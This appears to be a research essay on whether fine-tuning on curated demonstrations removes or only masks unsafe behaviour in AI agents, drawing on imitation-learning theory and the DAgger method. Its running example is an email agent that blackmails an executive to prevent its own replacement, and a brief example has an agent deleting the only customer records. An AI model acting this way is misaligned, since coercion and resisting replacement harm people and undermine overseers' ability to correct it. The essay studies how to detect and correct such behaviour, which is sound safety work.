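# Does fine-tuning on curated demonstrations remove an AI agent's unsafe dispositions or only mask them?

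## What it would mean to remove an unsafe disposition

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading messages, calling software tools and using the results to decide what to do next. When developers find that an agent behaves unsafely, they often correct it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce examples of the behavior they want. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the agent's tendency to act unsafely or only teaches it to act safely in situations that resemble the examples.

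Take an agent that manages a company's email and can send messages without approval. It reads that an executive plans to replace it with another system that afternoon, and it has also read in the inbox that the executive is having an affair. In some fraction of runs, the agent threatens to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the replacement. This scenario follows a safety evaluation by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Suppose the agent's developers then fine-tune it on several thousand transcripts in which an agent in the same position declines to threaten anyone, and the threats stop in their next round of tests.

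### The email agent in technical terms

A state is everything the agent acts on at one moment. For language model agents, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define it as the whole interaction so far: the opening instructions x, every earlier action a and every observation o that came back. At step t this gives

s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).

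The agent's state therefore includes the emails it has already sent. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Here the trained model is the policy, and an action is a stretch of text, such as some reasoning followed by a command to send a message.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and desired actions. The developers' transcripts are curated demonstrations, because somebody selected, filtered or rewrote them until they showed only safe behavior. They are also off-policy data if another model or a person produced them; on-policy data would come from runs of the email agent itself. SFT goes through the demonstrated actions token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and adjusts the model's parameters to make each one more probable. For a demonstrated action of m tokens in state s, training lowers the loss

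−[log π(token 1 | s) + log π(token 2 | s, token 1) + … + log π(token m | s, tokens 1 to m−1)].

Researchers in imitation learning, the field that trains machines to copy recorded behavior, call the same procedure behavior cloning.

In philosophy, a glass has the disposition to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out several attempts to define such claims. The definition that fits a policy best comes from the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. On their account, an object is disposed to do something in a given condition if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the fully specified cases of that condition. Similarly, an unsafe disposition is a tendency to act unsafely in some set of states, whether or not those states have yet occurred. The known difficulty with the account is that nobody has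 a good way to weigh infinitely many cases against one another. The same difficulty applies to agents, so the claim "the agent no longer threatens people" means little unless we specify which states count.

### Suppression, removal and masking

Let r(s) be the probability that a policy π acts unsafely in state s, which is the sum of π(a | s) over all unsafe actions a. We write this probability as r_old for the agent before the correction, r_new for the agent after it, and r_ref for a comparable model that never had the disposition.

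Suppression means that r_new is lower than r_old on average over the states in some test, whatever the cause. Removal over a range of states is stricter, because it requires r_new(s) to fall to about r_ref(s) in every state in that range. Masking means that r_new is low in the states that the developers trained on or tested, but stays near r_old and well above r_ref in other states. Invented figures for the email agent show how the three relate.

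| State | Before training | After training, masked | After training, removed | Never had the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement notice arrives by email, as in the demonstrations | 40% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The same notice appears in a calendar entry | 35% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| The notice arrives after the agent has sent the executive an angry message | 60% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

A developer who tests only with emailed notices sees the rate fall from 40% to 1% in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Intermediate outcomes are also possible. If the rate with a calendar entry fell from 35% to 12%, the training would have had an effect beyond its examples but would not have removed the disposition over that range.

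The word "masking" comes from the same philosophical literature. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers call the packing a masker. By contrast, David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* describes glassblowers annealing a newly made joint, which makes the joint less fragile. Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is still disposed to break when struck, and say instead that it is disposed to break when struck without packing. This report doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the same blows to break the same glass, and a list of breakage rates by state records what they expect.

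A corrected model should be compared with another model, rather than with a standard of zero unsafe behavior, partly because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. A better reason comes from a dispute over the term "machine unlearning". In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for reserving the term for deleting the influence of a specified set of training data, and for judging success by how closely the result matches a model retrained without that data. A model that refuses every question can score perfectly on a test of forgetting and still look nothing like the retrained model. Similarly, an email agent that refuses to write to executives at all would never threaten one, but it would clearly differ from an agent that merely has no disposition to make threats. Yoon and colleagues would not call correcting the email agent unlearning, because the developers'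 target is a rule of conduct and not a dataset, but the same kind of comparison is still the right one here.

The comparison model can be hard to find. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model to study how to remove it can keep a copy from before the planting. If the threats grew out of ordinary training on human writing, no such copy exists. Researchers can instead compare the same model's behavior in different situations. Anthropic's evaluation, for example, has a control version in which emails state clearly that nobody will replace the agent. This comparison shows how much the prospect of replacement increases how often the agent makes threats, but not what a model without the disposition would do when facing replacement.

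A tester cannot infer an agent's disposition from a good answer. Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that the same compliant response can come from a stable representation of the value at stake, a reaction to cues associated with evaluation, a refusal mechanism, or even a deceptive strategy. Each of these would produce a different pattern of unsafe behavior rates across situations outside the test.

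### How much removal is enough

Removal always holds over some range, and three ranges come up again and again in arguments about fine-tuning, often without a label.

The most modest claim is that fine-tuning has removed the disposition in the states the agent will reach. These are the situations the corrected agent encounters in actual use, including those its own earlier messages helped create. Rare situations count too, since an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day will meet a one-in-10,000 situation about ten times daily.

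If an unsafe disposition has been removed on every possible input, the agent must behave safely even in states that ordinary use would never produce. For example, someone might give the agent a forged history in which it has already written half of a threatening email, and see whether it completes the email. One unsafe response would disprove the claim that the disposition is gone on every input, but no finite number of tests can prove it.

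Removal inside the model is an even stronger standard, which requires that nothing of the behavior remain stored in the parameters. Two models could respond identically to every input and still differ here, because a little further training might bring the threats back much faster in one than in the other. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes this distinction for unlearning. It uses "oracle matching" for the goal of producing the same outputs as a model that never trained on the unwanted data, and treats resistance to relearning separately. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, likewise score immediate suppression separately from durability, which is how well the suppression holds when training continues.

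*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a similar progression from behavioral suppression, through weakening of the model's internal representations, to "true forgetting", which it defines as behaving equivalently to a model trained from scratch without the data. That definition alone concerns only outputs, but the survey also requires the defense to hold against an attacker who has the parameters, which makes the standard depend on the model's internals as well.

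How thoroughly a developer needs to remove the disposition depends on who can give the model inputs or retrain it. A company that runs the email agent only in its own product, on tasks that change little, might reasonably accept removal only in the states the agent will reach. That is not enough if outsiders can write any input they like. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can retrain the model, so any trace of the disposition still stored in them becomes a practical concern.

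### Knowing how to threaten

"Nothing of the behavior remains stored" must mean that the model is no longer disposed to use its knowledge of blackmail to commit it, not that the knowledge is gone. A useful email agent has to recognize an extortion attempt in the inbox and warn the target, and a model that can do that has most of what it needs to write one. The comparison model has this knowledge too.

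Researchers who evaluate AI systems distinguish capability from propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, and models the two differently. In its model, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but a propensity has an ideal band, and a system can fail by being above or below it. For example, an email agent with no inclination to press people will never chase an overdue invoice, and one with far too much will threaten them. Training hard against threats can push this inclination below the band, and counting threats would not reveal the problem.

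An agent that is capable of harm but not inclined to it is still dangerous, since a person could instruct it to write a blackmail threat. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that this risk is "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for measuring both what harmful things a system can do and how inclined it is to do them. Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations targets the inclination, so it has not failed just because the corrected agent can still explain how blackmail works.

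### Two ways for the states to change

The argument so far depends on states that the demonstrations leave out. An agent can reach these states through two kinds of covariate shift, which is any difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) distinguishes a shift that the policy itself induces from one that comes from uncertainty in the environment. We can call these self-induced shift and external shift.

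Self-induced shift arises because an agent's actions affect the states it encounters later. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that learns to drive from human recordings. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the car learns to rely on its previous action when choosing the next. If it then brakes once by mistake while driving itself, that mistake becomes part of the input to its next decision, so it brakes again and ends up in a situation that the human driver never showed it how to leave.

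The email agent can do the same with words. Suppose it answers the replacement notice with a slightly hostile message, short of a threat, and the executive replies angrily. The agent is now in a quarrel that it started. None of the several thousand transcripts contains such a quarrel, because the agent in them never wrote the hostile message. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, describes this as a limitation of all forms of behavior cloning, which train the policy on demonstrated states but not on the unseen states that its own errors lead to.

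External shift can happen even when the agent does nothing wrong, because the task, tools, instructions or users change. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to put a red block into a bowl and then has to work where the table and bowl have different colors than in training. For the email agent, the company might add a chat tool, rewrite the opening instructions, or open an office where staff write in another language.

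We can separate the two by writing the frequency of states as d(π, E), which depends on the policy π and the environment E. The demonstrations come from d(π_demo, E_train), while the agent in use encounters states from d(π_agent, E_use). The self-induced part of the difference comes from replacing π_demo with π_agent, and the external part comes from replacing E_train with E_use. Developers can find self-induced states by running the agent in the old environment and looking at where it ends up, but they can't learn from those runs how it would handle a chat tool that nobody has installed yet. The two parts can also combine, as when an unfamiliar tool causes a small mistake and the agent's reactions to it lead further from the demonstrated states.

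### What people expect SFT to do

Some researchers expect SFT to overwrite the old behavior. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that alignment is a thin, detachable layer, because SFT changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. On this view, fine-tuning produces a different policy rather than "a pristine core plus a mask". Several thousand gradient updates cannot be switched off, unlike a filter that screens the agent's outgoing mail and leaves the model itself unchanged.

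Others expect fine-tuning to add only a local exception to the unsafe disposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites Jain and colleagues' argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper", which suppresses existing capabilities without fundamentally removing them. *TuCo* (2025) describes these wrappers as usually concentrated in a small part of the network and easy to remove with more fine-tuning. This is plausible because the training pressure on the model fades once it reproduces the demonstrations. A small change that makes the model switch to a polite refusal when it detects a replacement notice would be enough to reproduce them.

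Under both expectations, SFT alters the model's own parameters. The two expectations differ on how far the effect reaches. A change to shared parameters can have a narrow effect, so the absence of a separate layer does not refute the wrapper view.

How far the effect of fine-tuning extends may instead depend on the demonstrations' coverage, the extent to which they include the states that the policy will meet. He and colleagues hypothesize that suppression lasts only if the model can recover from a wide range of partly misaligned states, an idea they take from classical imitation learning. They also distinguish behavior with a narrow trigger, which developers can target with matching examples, from behavior that appears across many unrelated prompts and has no specific trigger to target.

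It also matters which rule the model learns from the examples. The same transcripts fit both "do not coerce people" and "do not make threats when an email announces a replacement", and the actions alone don't favor the broader rule. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the blackmail scenario itself.

This last expectation is the easiest to agree with because it can be made to fit any result. After a failure one can say that coverage was too thin, and after a success that it was adequate. The expectation is testable only if someone specifies the coverage and the lesson beforehand. For example, the agent could read the notice in the calendar entry when every demonstration used email. If SFT overwrites the disposition, the agent should rarely make threats in this case. If SFT adds a local exception, the old rate of threats should return. If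 coverage and content determine the result, it should change when the developers vary where the notice appears, or when they write transcripts that give a reason for declining that has nothing to do with email.

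## What imitation constrains and what it leaves open

None of these expectations follows from the training objective, because behavior cloning scores a policy only on the states in the demonstrations. Imitation learning theory shows how much can go wrong in other states and when a cloned policy will avoid them.

### The cloning objective

Researchers in this field call the source of the demonstrations the expert, whether it is a person or another model. We write its policy as π_demo. Behavior cloning searches for the policy π that minimizes

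L(π) = average of −log π(a | s), over states s from d(π_demo, E_train) and actions a from π_demo(· | s).

With real data, the average is over the recorded transcripts. The policy in training appears inside the logarithm but doesn't affect which states are averaged. Developers would prefer the objective given in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), where s comes from the states that π itself visits. This objective is harder to minimize because those states change whenever the policy does, and in an unknown environment developers can find them only by running the policy.

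A state that never occurs in the demonstrations has zero weight in L. The masked and the fully corrected versions of the email agent respond identically to emailed replacement notices and differ only in other states, so their cloning losses are equal. Adding ten thousand more transcripts without quarrels would not change this. A low loss is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning removed the disposition rather than masked it.

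The loss can be low even when the model often makes a serious mistake in states the demonstrations cover. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, gives a version of the loss that weights every token of a response equally, whether it belongs to the action or to filler in the reasoning. Suppose a demonstrated response is 500 tokens long and one token decides between declining and threatening. If the model gets this token right only half the time, its average loss per token rises by about 0.0014 (ln 2 divided by 500), which a developer watching the loss curve would hardly notice.

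### How small errors can grow

To turn the gap in the objective into an amount of harm, let each step cost 1 if the agent acts unsafely and 0 otherwise. The total cost J(π) over an episode of T steps is then the expected number of unsafe actions, and it is zero for an expert that always acts safely. Let ε be the average rate at which the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert's, measured in the expert's states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that Ross and colleagues restate as

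J(π) ≤ J(π_demo) + T²ε.

The reasoning is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Imagine the expert and the clone running the same episode in parallel. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states, so ε describes the clone accurately. Over T steps, the expected number of disagreements along the expert's path is Tε, so the chance of at least one is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the clone may be in states the expert never visited. Since ε doesn't measure the clone's behavior there, we have to assume the maximum cost of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying this total by the Tε bound on the chance of a disagreement gives T²ε.

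For a 100-step episode with an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows up to 10 unsafe actions. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number would be at most Tε, or 0.1.

A small example from a Harvard course (Janson, 2024, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*) shows that the worst case can happen, which the derivation does not. An expert starts in state s0, moves to s1, and stays there, earning one point per step. The clone takes the wrong action in s0 with probability Tε and lands in s2, where it also acts wrongly and earns nothing. Its average error on the expert's states is still ε, because s0 accounts for only one of the T steps. Its errors in s2 don't count, since the expert never goes there. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone takes the wrong action in s0 in 10% of episodes and loses an average of 9.9 of the 99 available points.

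The quadratic growth does not depend on a badly chosen learner, though one can object that the example assumes a bad clone. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* against Ross and Bagnell's own example, where cloning copies the expert perfectly after one demonstration. But they also prove that, with N demonstrations in an environment of |S| states, any learner can face a problem on which it loses on the order of |S|T²/N, even if it can query the expert during training. In states it has never seen, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it must act arbitrarily.

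### A masked disposition over 100 steps

The following example uses invented figures to show what this means for safety. An agent begins each episode in states like those in its demonstrations, where it always acts safely. At each step it has a 0.001 probability of leaving those states by doing something harmless in itself, such as sending a slightly hostile message. Once outside, it never returns, and it acts unsafely 90% of the time.

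The chance that the agent leaves the demonstrated states within 100 steps is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The probability that it has left by the start of step t is 1 − 0.999^(t−1). Summed over all 100 steps, this gives an average of 4.79 steps outside per episode. The agent acts unsafely in 90% of those steps, so it averages about 4.3 unsafe actions per episode. A developer who tests the agent only in demonstrated states will find no unsafe actions, however many tests they run.

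| Steps per episode | Episodes in which the agent leaves | Expected unsafe actions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 331 |

Lengthening an episode from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the expected number of unsafe actions by more than a hundred, as the quadratic bound would suggest. By 1,000 steps the growth slows, because most episodes have already gone wrong and each can go wrong only once.

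Hardly any episode has close to the average of 4.3 unsafe actions. More than nine in ten have none, and those in which the agent leaves have about 45 on average. A developer who ran the agent through complete episodes, instead of testing it in prepared states, would therefore find the problem quickly, with about a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe action in 30 episodes.

Two assumptions in the invented example don't depend on how the agent behaves in the demonstrated states. The first is that the agent acts unsafely 90% of the time once it leaves those states. If fine-tuning had removed the disposition, the agent would leave just as often but do no harm when it did. The second is that it never returns. If it returned after five steps on average, the expected number of unsafe actions would fall from 4.3 to about 0.4, which is why the ability to recover matters so much to methods that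 collect corrections on the agent's own runs.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

The example fixes the chance of leaving at 0.001 per step. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, training can lower this chance so far that the length of the episode no longer matters. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates this theorem for language models and treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning.

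The theorem assumes that developers have n complete episodes, sampled independently from the expert in a fixed environment, and that training finds the policy with the lowest log-loss on them. It also assumes that the expert is realizable, which means that Π, the set of policies the model could represent, contains the expert's policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(clone's episodes, expert's episodes) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

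Here |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. T does not appear on the right-hand side. If the expert is deterministic, D² is at least as large as the probability that the clone departs from the expert at any point in an episode, so the formula limits that probability too. With a million candidate policies, 5,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the clone departs in at most 0.7% of episodes, whether they last 100 steps or 10,000. Real language models have far more than a million possible settings, so this figure only illustrates the formula.

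The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking logs turns this product into a sum, and the environment's part of the sum is the same for every policy. Minimizing the cloning loss therefore means finding the policy that makes the complete recorded episodes most probable. The T²ε bound still holds, but it is stated for a given ε. A longer demonstration contains more actions to learn from, and under the theorem's assumptions this reduces ε fast enough to offset the extra steps.

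To convert departures into costs, the theorem needs a limit on the cost of a single episode. If any episode that contains an unsafe action has a cost of 1, the limit is 1 and the guarantee doesn't depend on episode length. If we count unsafe actions instead, the limit is the episode length T, and the guarantee can still grow in proportion to T. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) mentions a further condition, that the policy shares its parameters across time steps. This helps to reconcile the theorem with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns tabular policies. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, whereas a table has a separate entry for each situation, so what it records for step 5 doesn't help at step 50.

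Experiments support the theorem where its assumptions hold. Spencer and colleagues trained a clone on 25 expert demonstrations for each of seven standard control tasks, and nearly every clone performed within the expert's margin of error. On a simulated two-legged walker, for example, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. They note that earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning on some of these tasks, and that better optimization and different model classes produced reasonable results.

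*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with language models on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. To ensure that the expert was realizable, the researchers trained a base model with reinforcement learning to serve as the expert, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the expert's answers. The copy matched the expert's accuracy, and on the puzzles it also came close to the expert on problems outside the training distribution. When the demonstrations instead came from a much stronger model or from reference solutions, SFT fell well short, generalized substantially worse and caused more forgetting. The contrast doesn't perfectly isolate realizability, since reference solutions also differ greatly in style from what the student would write. Still, it suggests that developers correcting an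 agent should prefer demonstrations from a closely related model.

A guarantee of this kind would be useful for the email agent. If the agent left the demonstrated states in 0.7% of episodes instead of 9.5%, it would take at most about 0.6 unsafe actions per 100-step episode on average. Its 90% rate of unsafe actions outside those states would not change. Under the theorem, a masked disposition surfaces less often, which reduces harm in ordinary use, but this is no reason to think the disposition is gone.

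### When the assumptions fail

Curated demonstrations can violate realizability when the editor uses information the agent lacks. An editor who rewrites a transcript usually knows how the episode ended. If the editor makes the agent refuse a request because it later proved to be a trap, no policy that acts only on the agent's own state can reliably reproduce that choice. Rohatgi and colleagues list such privileged information among the causes of misspecification, the opposite of realizability. They prove that under misspecification, minimizing the log-loss can yield a policy whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to the episode's length, even though the set Π contains a policy whose distance does not. They also show that every objective made up of separate per-token losses faces a similar barrier.

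Errors in the demonstrations harm learning even when the model could represent a perfect expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that tries to match an expert from demonstrations in which each action is replaced by noise with probability η. It proves that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the learner knows the noise rate and what the noise looks like. This is because long demonstrations are rarely free of errors; at a 5% error rate, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are. The exponential growth is a worst case, and many slips in a transcript are harmless. But the result means that a filter that lets through a few bad actions per transcript may do more harm in long tasks than in short ones.

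Agents trained by cloning do drift in practice. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) examines two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that other developers had cloned from an Anthropic model's work on software bugs. The researchers chose ten problems, ran each model 50 times, and used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to measure how far the cloned models' runs were from the Anthropic model's. The gap widened as the episodes went on, while random subsets of the Anthropic model's own runs stayed close to one another. This shows that the demonstrations represent the states late in a task worst, though a growing distance does not necessarily mean more errors, let alone more unsafe acts.

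### How far coverage helps

If the model cannot match the expert exactly, the next-best protection is for the demonstrations to include the states that the model's errors lead to. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) summarizes theoretical work showing that some measure of this coverage is unavoidable when a model learns from fixed demonstrations and cannot represent the expert. Spencer and colleagues use a density ratio, which is how often the trained policy meets a state divided by how often the expert does. They call the largest value of this ratio over all states C, and sort imitation problems into three regimes.

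In the Easy regime the expert is realizable, and the remedy is more data and a sufficiently flexible model. The Hard regime combines a model that can't represent the expert with states that the expert never visits, so C is infinite. There, Spencer and colleagues argue, quadratic growth is inevitable unless the learner can go back to the expert for more guidance. Between them is what they call the Goldilocks regime. The model still cannot represent the expert, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so C is finite and

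J(π) ≤ J(π_demo) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. No state is more than C times as common for the clone as for the expert, so the clone's error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Each error adds at most u, so the new term over T steps is CuTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 0.5 unsafe actions instead of 10. The new term offers no improvement once Cu reaches T.

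Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications, but curation can take an agent out of it. Suppose 1% of the steps in the raw transcripts occur during a quarrel, and 4% of the trained agent's steps do. The ratio of the agent's frequency to the demonstrated frequency is then 4 for those states. If the curators delete every transcript that contains a quarrel, because quarrels look bad in exemplary demonstrations, the demonstrated frequency drops to zero and the ratio becomes infinite. A better collection would keep the quarrels and show the agent calming them down.

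Language model agents pose a further difficulty because their state is the whole history. The density ratio of a history is the product of the ratios of its individual actions. An agent that is twice as likely as the expert to choose a curt reply at each of ten steps reaches the history with ten curt replies 1,024 times as often. C can therefore be very large when measured over exact histories, even if the agent closely resembles the expert at every step. In practice, developers have to hope that the model treats many different quarrels as alike, and the density-ratio bound does not show whether it will.

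### Continuous actions are worse

In some physical systems, errors grow much faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies controllers whose actions are real numbers, such as the force on a robot's joint. It proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even in stable systems, where the effect of any single disturbance dies away quickly, and for every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations.

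Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from its data which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Any smooth policy that imitates the experts well on the recorded states therefore destabilizes one of the two. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would imitate the experts badly. In a simulation of such a system, random actions made larger errors at first than the cloned policies, but these errors did not accumulate, and random actions ended up performing better than every learned policy.

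An imitator can avoid this result by committing to several actions at a time, as many robot policies do, or by using randomness that varies with the state, as diffusion policies do. Cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough, at least where the expert's own control keeps the system stable. If the system may be unstable and the demonstrations are not spread widely enough, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids exponential growth.

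An agent that writes emails chooses from a finite set of tokens, so it can reproduce the expert's choice exactly, whereas a controller that outputs real numbers will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues note that compounding error with discrete actions is at most polynomial in the number of steps, so their exponential result for continuous actions is not a reason to distrust SFT on text.

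### Changed tasks

All the guarantees so far compare the clone with the expert in the same environment. They cover self-induced shift, the states that the agent's own errors lead to, but not external shift. Here ε is an error rate over the state frequencies d(π_demo, E_train). If the company gives the agent a chat tool or rewrites its instructions, the relevant error rate is over d(π_demo, E_use), the states that a safe expert would meet in the new setting. The old demonstrations do not measure that rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

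Suppose the cloning were perfect, so that the agent's episodes in the old environment had exactly the same distribution as the expert's. The guarantee in Foster and colleagues' theorem approaches this case as n grows. The agent would then never start a quarrel there. But even with infinite data of the same kind, it could still make threats in 90% of quarrels, and nobody would find out until an executive started one or someone gave the agent a forged history with a quarrel in progress.

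*Learning When to Stop* treats a change in how the environment responds as a separate problem, and assumes that the learner has some trajectories from the changed environment, though without the expert's actions. Developers can similarly extend the classical guarantees by collecting new demonstrations after each change, if they know a change has happened.

### Where the model started

The theorems also don't account for what the model learned before fine-tuning. They describe a learner that chooses from a set of policies based on the demonstrations, and they assume either nothing or the worst about its behavior in states the demonstrations don't cover. But a developer correcting an agent starts with a particular policy that already determines how the agent acts in every state, including the unsafe actions that prompted the correction.

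A single training step shows how the old policy might survive. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and suppose the step makes a demonstrated action a in state s more probable by moving θ a small distance η along the gradient of log π(a | s). For an unsafe action a′ in some other state s′, the effect is approximately

change in log π(a′ | s′) ≈ η × ⟨∇ log π(a′ | s′), ∇ log π(a | s)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. If the product is negative, a lesson about emailed notices also makes threats in quarrels less likely. If it is near zero, the threats keep the probability they had before. A positive product would make them more likely. Masking is what results when these products are strongly negative for states like the demonstrated ones and close to zero for the rest.

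How to interpret the T²ε bound therefore depends on the model's past. The bound assumes that every step outside the demonstrated states goes wrong, which is far too pessimistic for a model that never had an unsafe disposition. The assumption is much closer to the truth for a model that used to threaten people in 60% of quarrels and may revert to that behavior in states the demonstrations don't cover. But that past may also include a general understanding of coercion, which the theorems also leave out, and fine-tuning could draw on it to make the inner product negative across a wide range of states. The size and sign of that product depend on the model and on the content of the demonstrations, so researchers have to measure them experimentally.

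## Corrections gathered in states the agent reaches itself

If the old policy still determines what an agent does in states that the demonstrations leave out, developers can run the agent, see which of those states it reaches, and supply safe actions for them. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which later methods for language model agents mostly adapt.

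### How DAgger works

DAgger needs an expert that developers can consult during training, because recordings made in advance can't answer questions about new states. It has five steps:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them, as in behavior cloning.
2. Run the current policy and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and attach the answer to the state as a label.
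4. Add the labeled states to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks from round to round. Early policies make many mistakes, so without this help they may spend their runs in states that better policies never visit. But Ross and colleagues report that the simplest schedule, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best.

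If the email agent from the earlier invented example ran a thousand times for 100 steps each, about 95 runs would contain a quarrel, for a total of about 4,800 quarrel states. The expert might label these states with an apology or an offer to bring in a colleague. If retraining cut the rate of unsafe actions in quarrels from 90% to 1%, the expected number of unsafe actions per run would fall from 4.3 to about 0.05, even if the agent started as many quarrels as before.

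### What one mistake costs

Let ε now be the average rate at which the policy departs from the expert in the policy's own states. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π_demo) + uTε,

where u is again the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For behavior cloning, which controls ε only in the expert's states, the corresponding term was T²ε.

To derive the new term, suppose the learner acts for the first part of an episode and the expert finishes it. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action. The learner's choice differs from the expert's with probability ε on average, and a different choice adds at most u to the cost. After T such moves, an episode the expert controlled throughout becomes one the learner controls throughout, so the added cost is at most uTε. Because the learner controls every step before each handover,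 ε is its error rate in the states it reaches itself.

DAgger is a way to make that error rate small. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies does nearly as well in the states it reaches itself as the best single policy could do on all the states gathered. The error is small only if the model can represent a policy that fits the expert's labels across those gathered states. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A language model's loss doesn't have this shape, so for agents the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee it.

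The value of u depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If the expert needs only a few steps to get back to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake, u stays small however long the episode is. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 if a mistake adds one unit of loss and 0.5 if it adds five.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Now suppose that an agent with access to a company's files deletes the only copy of the customer records at step 10 of a 100-step episode, and that each step without the records adds a penalty of 1. An expert who takes over at step 11 can't restore them, so the mistake adds 91 in total. The same mistake at step 1 would add 100. In general u can be as large as T, and then the bound uTε equals T²ε, which is 10 again, as it was for cloning.

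The choice of cost can hide this problem. If the cost is the number of unsafe actions, the deletion has a cost of 1 and a safe expert adds nothing afterwards, so u is 1. A threatening email that the recipient ignores would also have a cost of 1. For an agent that can delete backups, transfer money or publish private data, developers need a cost that reflects how long the damage lasts.

DAgger can still help prevent an irreversible act. The expert labels the state in which the agent chose to delete the records, and training on that label makes the choice less likely. But labels from later states can't reduce the harm, so preventing it depends on the agent's decision before the deletion. The developers also have to collect their data in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, because the agent carries out its mistakes during collection.

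### Corrections for software agents

For a language model agent, a correction at turn 20 has to include the agent's own first 19 turns, because they are part of the state. The expert that supplies the correction is usually a stronger model. Two studies have tested this kind of training on software bugs.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* describes a method in which a student model starts work on a bug and an expert model takes over at a random turn. The expert gets the history in its usual format and isn't told that another model took the earlier steps. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the expert took over and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

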